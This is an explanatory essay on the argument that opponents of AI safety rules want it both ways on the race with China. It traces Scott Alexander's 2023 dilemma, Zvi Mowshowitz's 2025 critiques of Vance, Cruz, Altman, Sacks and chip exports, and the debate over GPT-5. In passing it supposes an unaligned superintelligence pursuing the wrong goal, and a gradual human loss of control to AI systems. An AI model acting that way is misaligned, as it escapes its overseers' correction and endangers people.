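# The charge that opponents of AI safety rules want it both ways on the race with China

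## The argument and its early form in 2023

In the American debate over artificial intelligence, some opponents of safety rules argue that the United States must beat China to advanced AI because the winner will shape the world. They also argue that AI is too ordinary a technology to need rules of its own. Critics reply that these claims conflict, because an ordinary technology would not decide who shapes the world, and a country could come second in developing one without serious harm.

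Zvi Mowshowitz, a former trader and professional player of the card game Magic, has often made this point in his newsletter, Don't Worry About the Vase, which covers AI in long weekly posts. He thinks AI more capable than people could well lead to human extinction. He also wants most other technology to move faster, so he is arguing with people he would otherwise count as allies.

Opponents of AI safety rules are usually called accelerationists. *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?*, a piece in the newsletter NonZero, defines accelerationists as people who think faster technological progress is almost always better and government regulation almost always bad. In the dispute over China, the word can be used more loosely for anyone who wants AI built fast and opposes rules aimed at its dangers. Many of these people would not call themselves accelerationists.

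Three other terms come up often. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend. Safety advocates worry most about an unaligned superintelligence, because people might be unable to stop it.

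"Race" can mean a contest to build superintelligence first, in which coming second could mean a permanent loss of power. It can also mean a contest for market share, over whose chips, models and services the world buys. A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, complains that the metaphor suggests a finish line, a loser, and even a decisive edge for the winner. Those implications fit the contest for superintelligence but mostly don't fit a contest for customers, which has no finish. An official who means only market share can talk about a race without believing in superintelligence.

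### Alexander on races

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a clear early version of the charge in *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, published in the spring of 2023. That March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, had called for a six-month pause in training AI models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. The economist Tyler Cowen argued for continuing to build AI. Mowshowitz summed up Cowen's case in *AI #5* as radical agnosticism about where AI leads, plus the thought that "things are going to get disrupted anyway and what about China?" Mentioning China was effective, and by July the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen was saying that his conversations about AI policy in Washington went very differently once China came up, Mollman (2023) reported in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations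 in D.C. ‘go very differently’*.

Alexander begins by looking for the winners among past technologies that changed everything. Thomas Edison got rich from electricity, but Menlo Park did not become a world power, and every developed country now has electric power. Karl Benz and Henry Ford founded great car companies, but Toyota and Tesla came along later and did just as well. Computers developed through many small improvements from Charles Babbage to Bill Gates, and the world's chip manufacturing ended up in Taiwan. Alexander argues that none of these technologies changed the balance of power, except perhaps briefly, when British codebreaking machines cracked Enigma.

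He accepts only military races as real, and his main example is the atomic bomb. He calls nuclear weapons a binary technology, meaning that a country either has them or does not. When the United States built stealth bombers, its rivals had somewhat less stealthy planes, but when it built the bomb they had only ordinary explosives, because there is no slightly worse nuclear weapon that destroys half a city.

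Alexander argues that AI mostly resembles the bomber. A country two years behind has a worse model, but it can advance by stealing or copying. The one exception he allows is a "fast takeoff", in which an AI system becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, the improved version does the same thing better, and within days or hours the process is far beyond what people can follow. A small lead would then become total. He writes that one could go to sleep with China six months ahead and wake to find that it has fusion power and starships. He doubted that this would happen with the AI methods of 2023, because compute, the processing power used to train and run models, so often limited progress.

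Alignment is also hardest in a fast takeoff. Developers normally find and fix a system's faults at one level of ability before moving to the next, but in a fast takeoff the system skips the levels in between. Everyone Alexander knew who believed in fast takeoffs also expected them to end in disaster. He therefore complained that "a lot of people want to have it both ways", dismissing alignment on the grounds that AI is just another technology, then refusing to slow down for it, saying America has to win.

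Alexander also makes a much more speculative argument. If the takeoff happens and the AI stays aligned, he thinks there will be so much wealth that it hardly matters whether Xi Jinping, Joe Biden or Mark Zuckerberg controls it, so long as the person in charge is not actively a sadist. He admits that the argument depends heavily on this proviso. Anyone who suspects that absolute power might corrupt a ruler can reject this argument, but the complaint about having it both ways does not depend on it.

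Alexander's historical examples drew the quickest objections. Soon afterwards, in *Open Thread 271*, he conceded that he had received good pushback, and pointed to several commenters and a 2023 paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe. The objectors argued that his examples had been races at the time. One commenter, who writes as Erusian, argued that the American lead in cars lasted from about 1900 into the 1960s, a period that included both world wars, and that Germany fought the second with many horses. Others answered that Germany was short of oil and less industrialised overall, so its lack of trucks was more a symptom of a weaker economy than a cause. That disagreement is hard to settle from history because rich countries tend to lead in many technologies at once. But the objectors did establish that having a technology first can be worth a lot for decades, including decades with wars,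 even if everyone has it today.

Alexander conceded that any technology with military uses is to some degree a race, but said that under most assumptions AI is one only in the way that stealth aircraft are. He objected to people who claim the stakes of the superintelligence scenario while leaving superintelligence out of their argument.

### The dilemma and its premises

Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

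1. Either AI will decide which country shapes the world's future, or it is an important technology of the ordinary kind.
2. If AI will decide the world's future, a mistake in building it could be catastrophic, and that danger justifies rules.
3. If AI is ordinary, a country that falls a few months behind loses little, and can catch up.
4. The rules in question would cost a few months at most.
5. So in neither case does the race with China defeat the case for rules.

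Suppose a rule lowers the chance of a disaster from badly aligned AI by *d* and raises the chance that China wins the race by *r*. If *D* is the harm from the disaster and *L* is the harm from losing the race, the rule is worth having when *d* × *D* is greater than *r* × *L*, leaving other costs and benefits aside. People who think AI will decide the world's future will usually have to put both *D* and *L* very high, and people who think it is ordinary will put both fairly low. The speaker Alexander has in mind inconsistently takes a high *L* from the first view and a low *D* from the second, so the risk of losing the race nearly always outweighs the rule's safety benefit.

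The same calculation also makes the second premise weaker than it looks. Even if AI is dangerous and will decide the world's future, the danger does not automatically outweigh the risk of losing the race. If a rule lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point and raises the chance of losing by one point, the answer depends on which outcome is worse, and a person who expects China's AI to be both tyrannical and badly aligned could decide to race. Alexander partly accepts this. His first choice is for everyone to cooperate on alignment, and his second is for "the good guys" to win. Erusian offered a version that would appeal more to a safety advocate, which is to get far ahead and then use the lead to slow down and be careful, as the United States could with nuclear safety. That position is consistent, but it is a poor argument against rules in general, because a lead helps safety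 only if someone eventually uses it to slow down, and a rule is one way to make sure that they do.

Much therefore depends on *r*, the amount by which rules raise the chance of losing. In a later post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Alexander grants that the more important one thinks AI will be, the more it matters that the free world gets it first. He then argues that safety rules affect the race so little that it is unclear whether they hurt or help. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*, a reply on the blog Strange Loop Canon, disputes this. It argues that many proposed state laws look sensible one at a time but are vague and differ from one another, and that modest rules grow. It cites financial regulation after 2008 and aviation security after the attacks of September 11. If that is right, the fourth premise fails, because a rule's effect on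 the race includes the effects of the rules that follow it. The objection has force against open-ended mandates but much less against a narrow requirement with an end date. In both cases, it is a complaint about regulation that would apply even without a race with China.

The argument gives no reason to think that AI is dangerous, since a person could accept every step and still believe that AI is an ordinary technology. Such a person can consistently oppose AI rules because they see nothing for the rules to prevent, but has to stop citing the race as though its outcome were all-important. The argument also doesn't support any particular rule. A bill may be badly drafted, target the wrong companies, or do nothing about the danger that inspired it (in the terms above, *d* may be zero), and the dilemma doesn't help determine whether a bill has any of these faults.

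The first premise is the most open to attack because there may be more than two cases. AI might matter far more than electricity did, enough to shape wars and economies for a generation, without ever reaching a point where the leader cannot lose. Alexander's concession about stealth aircraft suggests this possibility.

Other critics of the race case do not rely on a charge of inconsistency. *Regulate or Compete?*, a newsletter essay on American AI policy, takes the competition seriously and concludes that the United States was far enough ahead, and the risks large enough, to justify guardrails even if they stifle some innovation. This argument depends on the size of the American lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, accepts that AI raises real problems of national security but denies that removing safety oversight would solve them. Abiri calls the belief that it would the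 "Regulation Sacrifice", and thinks that policymakers in many countries have held it since 2022, each pointing to a rival. Unlike the dilemma, both arguments work against an opponent whose views are consistent. The dilemma, however, does not require an estimate of how far ahead America is.

### Mowshowitz and Andreessen in 2023

The phrase "both ways" is Alexander's. Mowshowitz made a related observation in April 2023, when he noticed that opponents of the proposed pause tended to raise the same objections together. They said that China would never agree, that nobody could enforce a pause, that it would do little for safety, and that it would cripple America's lead. He thought each objection was reasonable to raise. But some had no logical connection to the others, and people who held one usually held most of them, which made him suspect that they had some other reason for opposing the pause.

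He also argued that a six-month pause would not put the United States six months behind where it would otherwise have been. The letter asked only for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and work with existing models would continue. Mowshowitz thought that at most three companies could train such a system within six months, none of them Chinese. This argument applies the fourth premise to a real proposal, and he complained that he had yet to see an opponent of the pause answer it. Later that month China published draft rules for language models that he thought would be a severe handicap if Beijing enforced them even a little. China, which supposedly would never slow down, was proposing to do so for its own reasons. As he said, these were only drafts, and the Chinese military might press on regardless.

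In a June essay, Andreessen wrote that AI will not want to kill anyone, because it is a machine and will no more come alive than a toaster will. In the same essay, he argued that the bigger danger was China gaining dominance in AI, according to Slashdot's *Marc Andreessen Criticizes 'AI Doomers'*, a digest of CNBC's report.

This falls a little short of a textbook case. Comparing AI to a toaster makes it sound too ordinary for Chinese dominance to matter, but a machine can have no will of its own and still be important. Andreessen could hold that AI is immensely powerful and entirely obedient, so that the only question is who gives the orders. That would give him a high *L* and a low *D* with no contradiction. He would then need a reason to expect obedience from a system powerful enough to settle the contest between the United States and China, and the toaster comparison does not supply one.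 Alignment researchers worry about systems that pursue the wrong goal very competently, which a machine could do without being alive.

Mowshowitz responded to the essay, and to a piece by Cowen from the same weeks, with a theory of why two people he considered highly intelligent were making arguments he considered so poor. Perhaps they believed that public debate has a single dial for progress, covering housing and energy as well as AI, and that any talk of danger turns it down. Someone who believed this would judge a claim by which way it moves the dial, with little regard for whether it is consistent with their other claims. The theory, which Mowshowitz offered as a guess about motives, would explain how the same person could call AI harmless and also say it will decide the world's future. He thought there was some truth in the dial, too, and said that on any practical margin he would turn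 it up as far as it would go. So he proposed a trade in which people worried about extinction would argue harder for building houses and power plants, and their opponents would either debate AI on its merits or politely decline to discuss it.

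## Mowshowitz against the race case in Washington, February to July 2025

After Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025, officials regularly cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. Mowshowitz answered them in posts from February to July. Alexander had complained about people who invoke superintelligence when they talk about China but forget it when they talk about safety. Mowshowitz shared that complaint, but he spent much of these posts arguing that the officials who talked most about the race were not acting as though they wanted to win it.

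### Vance in Paris

Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety in November 2023, and China attended. France held its own summit in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. According to Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), a transcript of the speech, he promised to keep the most powerful AI systems in the United States and to block adversaries from getting dangerous ones. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, but by building power plants and chip factories. He put AI on a par with the steam engine and said that it would never replace human beings. He also said he did not mean that all concerns about safety "go out the window", as Hodges (2025) noted in *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, an approving opinion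 piece.

A person can compare AI to the steam engine and still want very much to lead in it, since Britain gained a great deal of power by industrialising first. The end of Vance's speech is harder to defend. He warned that holding back on things that "could be conceived as dangerous, like AI" would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders began. He treated the danger as something people might imagine, while claiming that caution would put the fate of the American experiment at risk.

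In *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit*, Mowshowitz called the speech madness. He pointed out that AI was already replacing people in some jobs, such as translation. He also wrote that he could have understood an administration determined to do whatever it took to beat China, though he would still have argued with it about the details. But this one was putting tariffs on steel and aluminium, threatening them on Canada, Mexico and even AI processors, barring wind and solar power from federal land, and restricting immigration. Vance had presented a "worker first" approach to immigration as part of his AI policy.

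A government that taxes imported steel may still sincerely want to lead in AI. But the tariffs show that the administration would accept some delay in AI for other things it valued, so it could not dismiss a safety rule just by saying that the rule might cause delay. It had to argue that the delay would do more harm than the rule would do good, and Vance made little argument of that kind in his speech.

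### Cruz and the internet

On 8 May the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race". Its chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, is a good test of the charge because he made both claims that day. He opened by saying that the country that leads in AI "will shape the 21st-century global order", according to Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) on Tech Policy Press. In the same statement he asked Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had regulated the internet. Later that day he said that the winner "will dominate the coming decades, both economically and militarily", according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*.

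Cruz had also thought about the danger. On his podcast he had asked Elon Musk about killer robots annihilating humanity, and Musk put the chance at 20 percent within a decade. If there were going to be killer robots, Cruz preferred that they be American rather than Chinese. That preference makes sense if the robots obey their owner, but not if they kill everyone.

Cruz's best defence is the internet, which transformed commerce and media under light regulation. Congress deregulated in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 and two years later stopped states from taxing the internet, and American companies went on to lead the world. Cruz told the committee that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. He credited technology and the shale boom with virtually all of the difference. He added that only 6 percent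 of the world's funding for AI startups goes to firms in the European Union, and he blamed European regulation. People who expect AI to be like the internet, only bigger, can badly want to win and also want few rules, because they deny that an important technology must be catastrophically dangerous.

That position is consistent, but it supports less than Cruz claimed. American leadership of the internet made a lot of companies rich and gave Washington some influence abroad. It did not give the United States military dominance over its rivals or stop China from heavily censoring its own internet while building companies as large as the one behind TikTok. If AI follows the same course, leading in it should bring the United States benefits of about the same size.

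The analogy also holds only if mistakes can be fixed. At the hearing Senator Bernie Moreno asked Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, whether the internet age had done a good job of protecting children. Altman answered, "not particularly". Cruz had just helped pass a bill against sexual images posted without consent, including AI fakes, about thirty years into the commercial internet. He could reasonably say that this is how a light touch should work, with Congress waiting for a specific harm and then legislating against it. He and Mowshowitz disagree mainly about whether anyone could still legislate after the first serious failure of a very capable AI system.

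The 2025 proposal also went well beyond the precedent, a 1990s moratorium that had covered taxes. A House committee had proposed to bar states for ten years from enforcing nearly any law regulating AI, except laws that promote it. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz objected that Congress was offering no federal rules in exchange and doubted that it would ever pass any.

### Altman's testimony

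The charge fits Altman better than Cruz, who compared AI to the internet and the car and did not predict superintelligence. In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), he said he was confident that AGI would arrive during Trump's time in office. He expected it to be the most powerful tool ever created, and wanted an American-led version to prevail over an authoritarian one. In person, Altman asked for "an approach like the internet". Two years earlier, he had suggested to senators that an agency should license powerful AI systems.

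Altman did not oppose all rules, though. He told Senator Brian Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient, and he agreed with Senator Amy Klobuchar that rules should depend on risk. Cruz had asked him about a process in which the government approves models in advance, and Altman called that "disastrous". Mowshowitz was working from a summary that described this as a requirement for developers to vet their own systems, and his question about whether OpenAI was planning not to vet them was unfair to Altman.

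His argument about the bills themselves was stronger. Schatz said nobody on his side was proposing European-style approval, but Cruz had just compared California's failed bill SB 1047 to that. As Mowshowitz describes it, the bill would have made developers of the most advanced models disclose that they were training one, share their safety plan, and take reasonable care against catastrophes. Altman could have opposed these requirements too, but his complaint about waiting for approval does not apply to them.

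### Adoption as the prize

Mowshowitz retold the hearing as a comic sketch and warned readers that only the words in quotation marks were real. He summed up its theme as "But race to what? Market share." He saw no sign that anyone there treated AI as more than a very important "Normal Technology and Mere Tool". This is slightly exaggerated, since Altman called for "humility and some caution" when Senator John Fetterman asked about the singularity, roughly what Alexander called a fast takeoff. But Altman mostly described the prospect as exciting, and the next senator asked about deepfakes.

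Mowshowitz was right about market share. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the committee that the race would depend mainly on "whose technology is most broadly adopted in the rest of the world". He noted that 18 percent of people live in China, 4 percent in the United States and 78 percent elsewhere. He expected network effects, meaning that a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. He also drew a lesson from Huawei, the Chinese company that sold 5G equipment to much of the world, that whoever arrives first is hard to displace. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, described a similar cycle in which more users attract more developers, who improve the technology and widen the lead.

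This reply is serious because it explains how a race over an ordinary technology could be urgent. Alexander's dilemma assumes that a country a few months behind in an ordinary technology can catch up. If the first supplier keeps its customers for decades, a delay of a few months could be expensive. Smith can therefore worry about slow approvals without saying anything about superintelligence.

Mowshowitz answered six days after the hearing, in *Fighting Obvious Nonsense About AI Diffusion* (2025). He argued that AI has remarkably little lock-in, because customers can usually switch to a better model at will, don't need a model that matches their chips, and will increasingly have AI to help them switch. In July, in *The Week in AI Governance*, he went further and said almost any model can run on almost any advanced chip, with an hour's notice to switch. A reader replied that this was right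 in direction but heavily overstated. Much of the software that makes models run efficiently is written for Nvidia's chips, and the reader thought replacing it would realistically take years.

If the reader is right, Nvidia has a hold on its customers. That is decent evidence of lock-in for chips, but Smith also needed evidence of lock-in for models, and there was not much. A country full of Nvidia chips can still run Chinese models on them, and several of the best are free to download. Senator Andy Kim asked Altman whether a country that builds on American infrastructure will more or less certainly end up using American applications, and Altman said that it was "marginally more likely". Altman thought that products people use every day for their hardest tasks have a stronger hold, though he admitted that he was talking up his own business.

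Mowshowitz also denied that modest rules would reduce adoption. He argued that businesses and governments will not use AI they cannot trust, that without suitable rules the courts will apply old laws never meant for AI, and that the American public, which already dislikes AI, may turn against it. Smith had told the senators something similar about the importance of trust for exports. On the other side, Altman said that OpenAI launches so many things late in Europe that "not available in the EU" had become an in-joke.

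These claims are compatible because a company can publish a safety plan without delaying a product, while waiting for a regulator usually causes a delay. Mowshowitz himself thought highly onerous European-style rules would threaten the American lead. He gave no measurement of how much trust a rule creates, so his claim that modest rules would speed up adoption is a plausible guess.

### Who should have the chips

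The argument about market share soon turned to exports. In its last days the Biden administration had issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited how many advanced chips about 120 of them could buy. Cruz and Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, both opposed it, and in May the Trump administration moved to scrap it. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, complained that almost 200 pages of regulation kept American technology even from close partners. He said the United States would lose the race unless it adopted the attitude behind Trump's promise to repeal ten regulations for every new one.

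Mowshowitz's reply contains his fullest version of the dilemma. If superintelligence is coming soon, as the leading AI companies were predicting and Sacks had agreed, then the race is to build it, and who has the compute matters far more than revenue from chip sales. If it is not coming soon, AI is a far more "ordinary" technology. America would still want market share, but the race would no longer be existential, and having more compute would still lead to better products. He concluded that America should keep its best chips away from China in either case.

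Alexander had used the two cases to defend safety rules, which might slow America down. Export controls are meant to slow China instead, so anyone who opposes them in the name of beating China has to explain how selling to China helps America win.

Nvidia, which wanted to sell to China openly, and others in the industry argued that if American companies did not sell, customers would buy elsewhere, giving Chinese chipmakers the revenue and experience they needed to improve. Mowshowitz replied that Chinese demand for AI chips already far exceeded supply, so Chinese makers had plenty of customers at home, and that Beijing was already pushing chip production as hard as it dared. Figures he quoted in July from Epoch, a research group, support him. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million processors to China. Nvidia could also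 sell everything it made to Western buyers, so each chip sent to China was one fewer for America. He proposed that the government buy any left over, and disclosed that he owned Nvidia shares.

A shortage in 2025 does not determine what happens over twenty years, and a ban on American chips gives Chinese companies a strong reason to develop their own. This is the best argument for selling the chips, and it is reasonable if AI is an ordinary technology. But if superintelligence is a few years away, the long run hardly matters, and the sales would give China compute when it matters most. The argument therefore assumes that the race will not be decided soon, which is hard to reconcile with speeches about the fate of the century.

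Not everyone Mowshowitz criticised wanted to sell to China. Smith wanted to remove the limits on the 120 countries but keep controls to stop chips from being diverted. Mowshowitz also thought some allies belonged in a better tier. Much of his disagreement with the White House was over whether to trust Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Malaysia with large numbers of chips. He was less fair to Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who had written with Selina Xu in the *New York Times* that whoever spreads a technology fastest wins. They repeated a joke that America should impose sanctions on China's soccer team too, so that it would improve. Mowshowitz took them to be arguing for an end to the controls. In the lines he quotes, they say only that Chinese entrepreneurs had found ways to do more with less, and that America should share more of its own work.

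### The AI Action Plan

In late July the administration published its AI Action Plan. The plan's introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance" and says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will gain economic and military benefits. In *America's AI Action Plan Is Pretty Good*, Mowshowitz called this a "Full Racing Mindset" but, to some readers' surprise, praised most of the proposals. They included research on understanding and controlling AI models, government testing of advanced models for national security risks, measures against the misuse of synthetic DNA, and better enforcement of export controls. He thought that people who were worried about AI and people who were not could agree on nearly all of this because, for now, "security is capability", meaning that a system is of little use if people can't rely on it.

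Most of these measures put few demands on AI companies, so the administration gave up little by accepting them. Still, the people who wrote the plan believed in the race and also wanted the government to look for dangers in advanced models, so believing in the race evidently does not commit anyone to ignoring safety.

The plan mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, although senior officials were calling AI a new industrial revolution. Mowshowitz wrote that there was "nothing inconsistent about that", since AI could matter as much as an industrial revolution without ever reaching AGI. This is a large concession, because it means a government can call AI enormously important and set out to lead in it, yet leave superintelligence out of its plans, without contradicting itself.

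He was much harsher about the rhetoric a few days later. In *The Week in AI Governance*, he complained that the administration was promoting a race likely to lead straight to superintelligence while measuring victory in market share. He thought such talk would push China to race harder and make later cooperation more difficult, though none of the plan's actual proposals would do so. He quoted Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, on three simultaneous races: American politicians wanted prestige, as in the space race; Chinese leaders wanted economic strength and influence abroad; and AI companies wanted to build something that could outthink people. Mowshowitz believed that many of the American politicians instead literally meant market share, mainly in chips, because they kept saying so.

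If Mowshowitz is right about those politicians, the charge of wanting it both ways mostly fails against them. In his account, they want to sell more chips than China, don't expect superintelligence, and oppose rules that might get in the way. He thinks this could get everyone killed, but his objection is that they are wrong about where AI is going.

### Advice on winning a race

Some people on Mowshowitz's own side disliked this approach. His May post had opened by saying that a government that put winning the race first should at least "try and actually win it". Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, called this bizarre in the comments on the forum LessWrong. He thought that people who reason abstractly about a slide towards some bad outcome can become almost offended when others fail to slide. He compared them to a customer who wants to explain economics to a shopkeeper who charges too little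 out of kindness. He also told an old joke about an engineer awaiting execution who helpfully points out why the guillotine keeps jamming. Ngo asked why, if the government was damaging its own chances in a race Mowshowitz opposed, he would advise it to stop, especially when the world needed cooperation on AI.

A commenter called orthonormal replied that Mowshowitz was arguing "X implies Y", meaning that anyone who thinks America should build superintelligence quickly, before China does, should also support restricting chip exports. Mowshowitz rejects that belief, but many of his readers hold it and oppose the restrictions, and he can show them that their own belief commits them to the policy. He also has separate reasons to favour it.

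The logic is sound, since one can show what follows from a premise without endorsing it. But Mowshowitz was partly speaking for himself, because he said in the same post that he strongly wanted America to lead in AGI and then in superintelligence. He can hold that view and still prefer that nobody build superintelligence soon, much as Alexander ranked cooperation first and an American victory second.

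Ngo was also asking about consequences, which the logic does not cover. Another commenter, Thane Ruthenis, welcomed policies that slowed American AI development, even some that helped other countries. He would rather have three more years before AGI than bet on American companies being more careful. He thought the best opposing argument was that keeping chips in Western hands could make a future ban easier to enforce. Mowshowitz's advice to build more power plants and admit more skilled immigrants would speed up American companies. So would export controls, if Mowshowitz is right that every chip kept out of China goes to a buyer in the West.

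## The reply that AGI is not near, August 2025 to January 2026

Opponents of AI safety rules could answer the charge by giving up one of their claims, and OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 made that easier. Many people had expected a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but GPT-5 looked like a modest improvement on OpenAI's existing models. Opponents could now say that AGI was not coming soon and that the government had nothing extraordinary to guard against.

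Sacks made this case within days, in a post on X that Lichtenberg (2025) reported in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*. "The Doomer narratives were wrong," he wrote. He said the pessimists had predicted a fast takeoff in which one model left the rest behind. Instead, he argued, the leading models scored about the same on standard tests, and the companies kept overtaking one another, which he thought impossible in a takeoff.

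He expected AI to remain a tool. Startups would build specialised products on top of general models, so no single system would capture all the value. People would still be needed because models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, needed heavy prompting, and produced work that someone had to check. He called AGI overhyped and the situation "Goldilocks", though he acknowledged that the situation could change.

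Tyler Cowen reprinted the post on his blog, Marginal Revolution, under the title *David Sacks is correct*. He was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme predictions about AI, "whether destructive or utopian".

Close competition shows that no takeoff had happened by August 2025. It is much weaker evidence that none will happen, because several companies could stay roughly even until one of their systems began to improve itself. A balance of power among many AI systems might not keep people safe either. Mowshowitz had argued in May that if people everywhere had copies of a superintelligence that did whatever its user asked, humanity would at best lose control gradually. Presumably those who let their systems make more decisions would outcompete those who held back.

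Sacks's argument also makes the race less urgent. If companies can overtake one another every few months, a company that loses a few weeks to a safety rule can catch up. Alexander had said in 2023 that AI would be a decisive race only in a fast takeoff, and Sacks was now denying that there was one. Yet Sacks wrote twice that competition helps America win the AI race, and he didn't say what America would lose by coming second. Cowen's version is more consistent. He doubted the utopian predictions as well as the destructive ones, which implies that there is less to gain from an American victory and less to fear from a Chinese one.

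### Was GPT-5 a sign of a slowdown?

Sriram Krishnan, who worked on AI policy with Sacks at the White House, went further than either of them, saying that the notion of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was "now effectively proven wrong". Mowshowitz replied in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, published on 9 September 2025, that Krishnan's view was reasonable if "imminent" meant within six months or perhaps a year. But he argued that policy has to look several years ahead, and that one model from one company could not prove much about that period.

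Mowshowitz also argued that GPT-5 was on trend. OpenAI had released several notable models between GPT-4 and GPT-5, including o1 and o3, but only one between GPT-3 and GPT-4, so users had already received much of the improvement under other names. OpenAI had also designed GPT-5 to be cheap to run. Altman said the company could have built another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it. An unreleased OpenAI model won gold that summer at the international olympiads in mathematics and programming.

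In *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment*, written in August, Mowshowitz blamed much of the disappointment with GPT-5 on a botched launch. OpenAI had limited how much people could use the model, removed older ones they liked, and used faulty software to choose which version of GPT-5 answered each question. Many people judged the model by its fast version when they should have tried the one that reasons at length. The title refers to January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a good model and many Americans overestimated how far China had caught up. Mowshowitz feared that Washington was now underestimating American progress. Dave Kasten, whose acquaintances in Washington treat him as their AI policy friend, said people who barely used AI kept asking him what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed.

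Some of the evidence went against Mowshowitz. He expected AGI somewhat later than he had before, according to *Zvi Mowshowitz on Longer Timelines, RL-induced Doom* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He also admitted that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had been wrong to predict in March that AI would write 90 percent of code within six months. Mowshowitz estimated that the figure in September was about 40 percent.

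Opponents of rules needed AGI to be far enough away for the government to ignore, but even sceptics didn't say it was. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI companies, wrote in the *New York Times* that GPT-5 had fallen short and that governments should rethink policies built on inflated expectations. Mowshowitz pointed out that Marcus's own estimate for AGI was roughly 8 to 15 years. The ten-year ban on state AI laws that House Republicans wanted would have lasted until about 2035, within that range. Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the September post, was more convinced than ever that language models would not become AGI, but still put the chance that they would transform the world, or end it, at about 20 percent.

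AI kept improving quickly through 2026 rather than slowing down, and agents that worked for long stretches on their own replaced many systems that needed constant prompting. Sacks was more accurate about competition, since several leading companies are still close to one another.

Mowshowitz also objected to how the word "race" was being used. The *Financial Times* had asked whether AI was hitting a wall, and suggested that the race was now less about bigger models than about products. Mowshowitz thought this was a false choice, because companies can sell products while they pursue AGI, and OpenAI had said during the GPT-5 launch that AGI or superintelligence remained its main goal. He wrote that people with an agenda had "repurposed and conflated" the word "race" to mean ordinary competition for customers. He added that the administration had made market share its goal months earlier, when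 it agreed to sell chips to the United Arab Emirates, so GPT-5 could not be the reason.

This complaint has little force against someone like Brad Smith, who was open about meaning a race for customers. It is stronger against a speaker who means the same thing but describes the stakes as if the race were for superintelligence.

### Sacks's own words

Sacks is the obvious test case. In 2024, before he joined the government, he wrote that AI was a wonderful tool but AGI was "a potential successor species", and that he was unsettled by OpenAI's mission to build AGI. Mowshowitz quoted this in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* (2025), a response to the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts.

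On 14 May 2025 Mowshowitz wrote that Sacks had explicitly endorsed the prediction of AGI within Trump's second term, but did not quote him. If Sacks did hold that view, he reversed it within three months, in his August post. Yet only weeks after making the claim, in *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode*, Mowshowitz concluded that the podcast's hosts did not expect even AGI, or at least often talked as if they didn't. They agreed several times that AI posed an existential risk, though he suspected that they sometimes meant a risk to jobs. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and the May remark is not enough to show that Sacks contradicted himself.

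The statements Mowshowitz did quote are compatible with the August post. In 2024 Sacks was talking about what AGI would be, and in 2025 about how close it was. A person can think that AGI would be dangerous and also that it is overhyped. If in May he did think AGI was near, then he changed his mind after seeing GPT-5, and his mistake was giving that model too much weight.

Sacks's view of the race itself seems to have stayed the same. In *America Makes AI Chip Diffusion Deal with UAE and KSA*, also from May 2025, Mowshowitz complained that Sacks took winning to mean market penetration and couldn't imagine an alternative. So Sacks was using GPT-5 as a new argument for a policy he already supported.

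His descriptions of the stakes are harder to defend. In July 2025, about two weeks before he called AGI overhyped, he said the consequences of losing the race were "unthinkable", according to Goldman (2025), in *Silicon Valley's elite descend on D.C. to celebrate Trump's AI Action Plan*. In January 2026, in a talk that All-In published, he likened Trump's call to win the race to Kennedy's call to win the space race. He was still warning that month that America could lose, as Bove (2026) reported in *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*. Losing chip sales to Huawei would hurt American companies, but "unthinkable" is too strong a word for that harm.

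Sacks has a possible defence. In his August post, he said the most likely AI dystopia was an alliance of corporate and state power that used AI for censorship and control. Someone who thinks China would export that system could fear a Chinese victory without expecting AGI. But China would have to dominate AI to impose it, and in the same post Sacks expected power to stay divided among many models. In the terms used earlier, he put *D*, the harm from an AI disaster, very low and left *L*, the harm from losing the race, very high. This is the pattern Alexander complained about, although Sacks never quite makes the two claims that would plainly contradict each other.

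### What a safety rule costs

Opponents can also say that rules take too much time whatever AI turns out to be. A month's delay might decide who builds superintelligence if it is near, or lose customers if AI is an ordinary technology. Almost any delay can sound dangerous when the lead over China is short. In June 2025 Sacks was warning technology leaders about overregulation, CIO Dive reported. He also said that China was perhaps three to six months behind, and the White House later explained that he meant models, not chips, according to PC Gamer's *Trump's AI czar echoes Jen-Hsun*.

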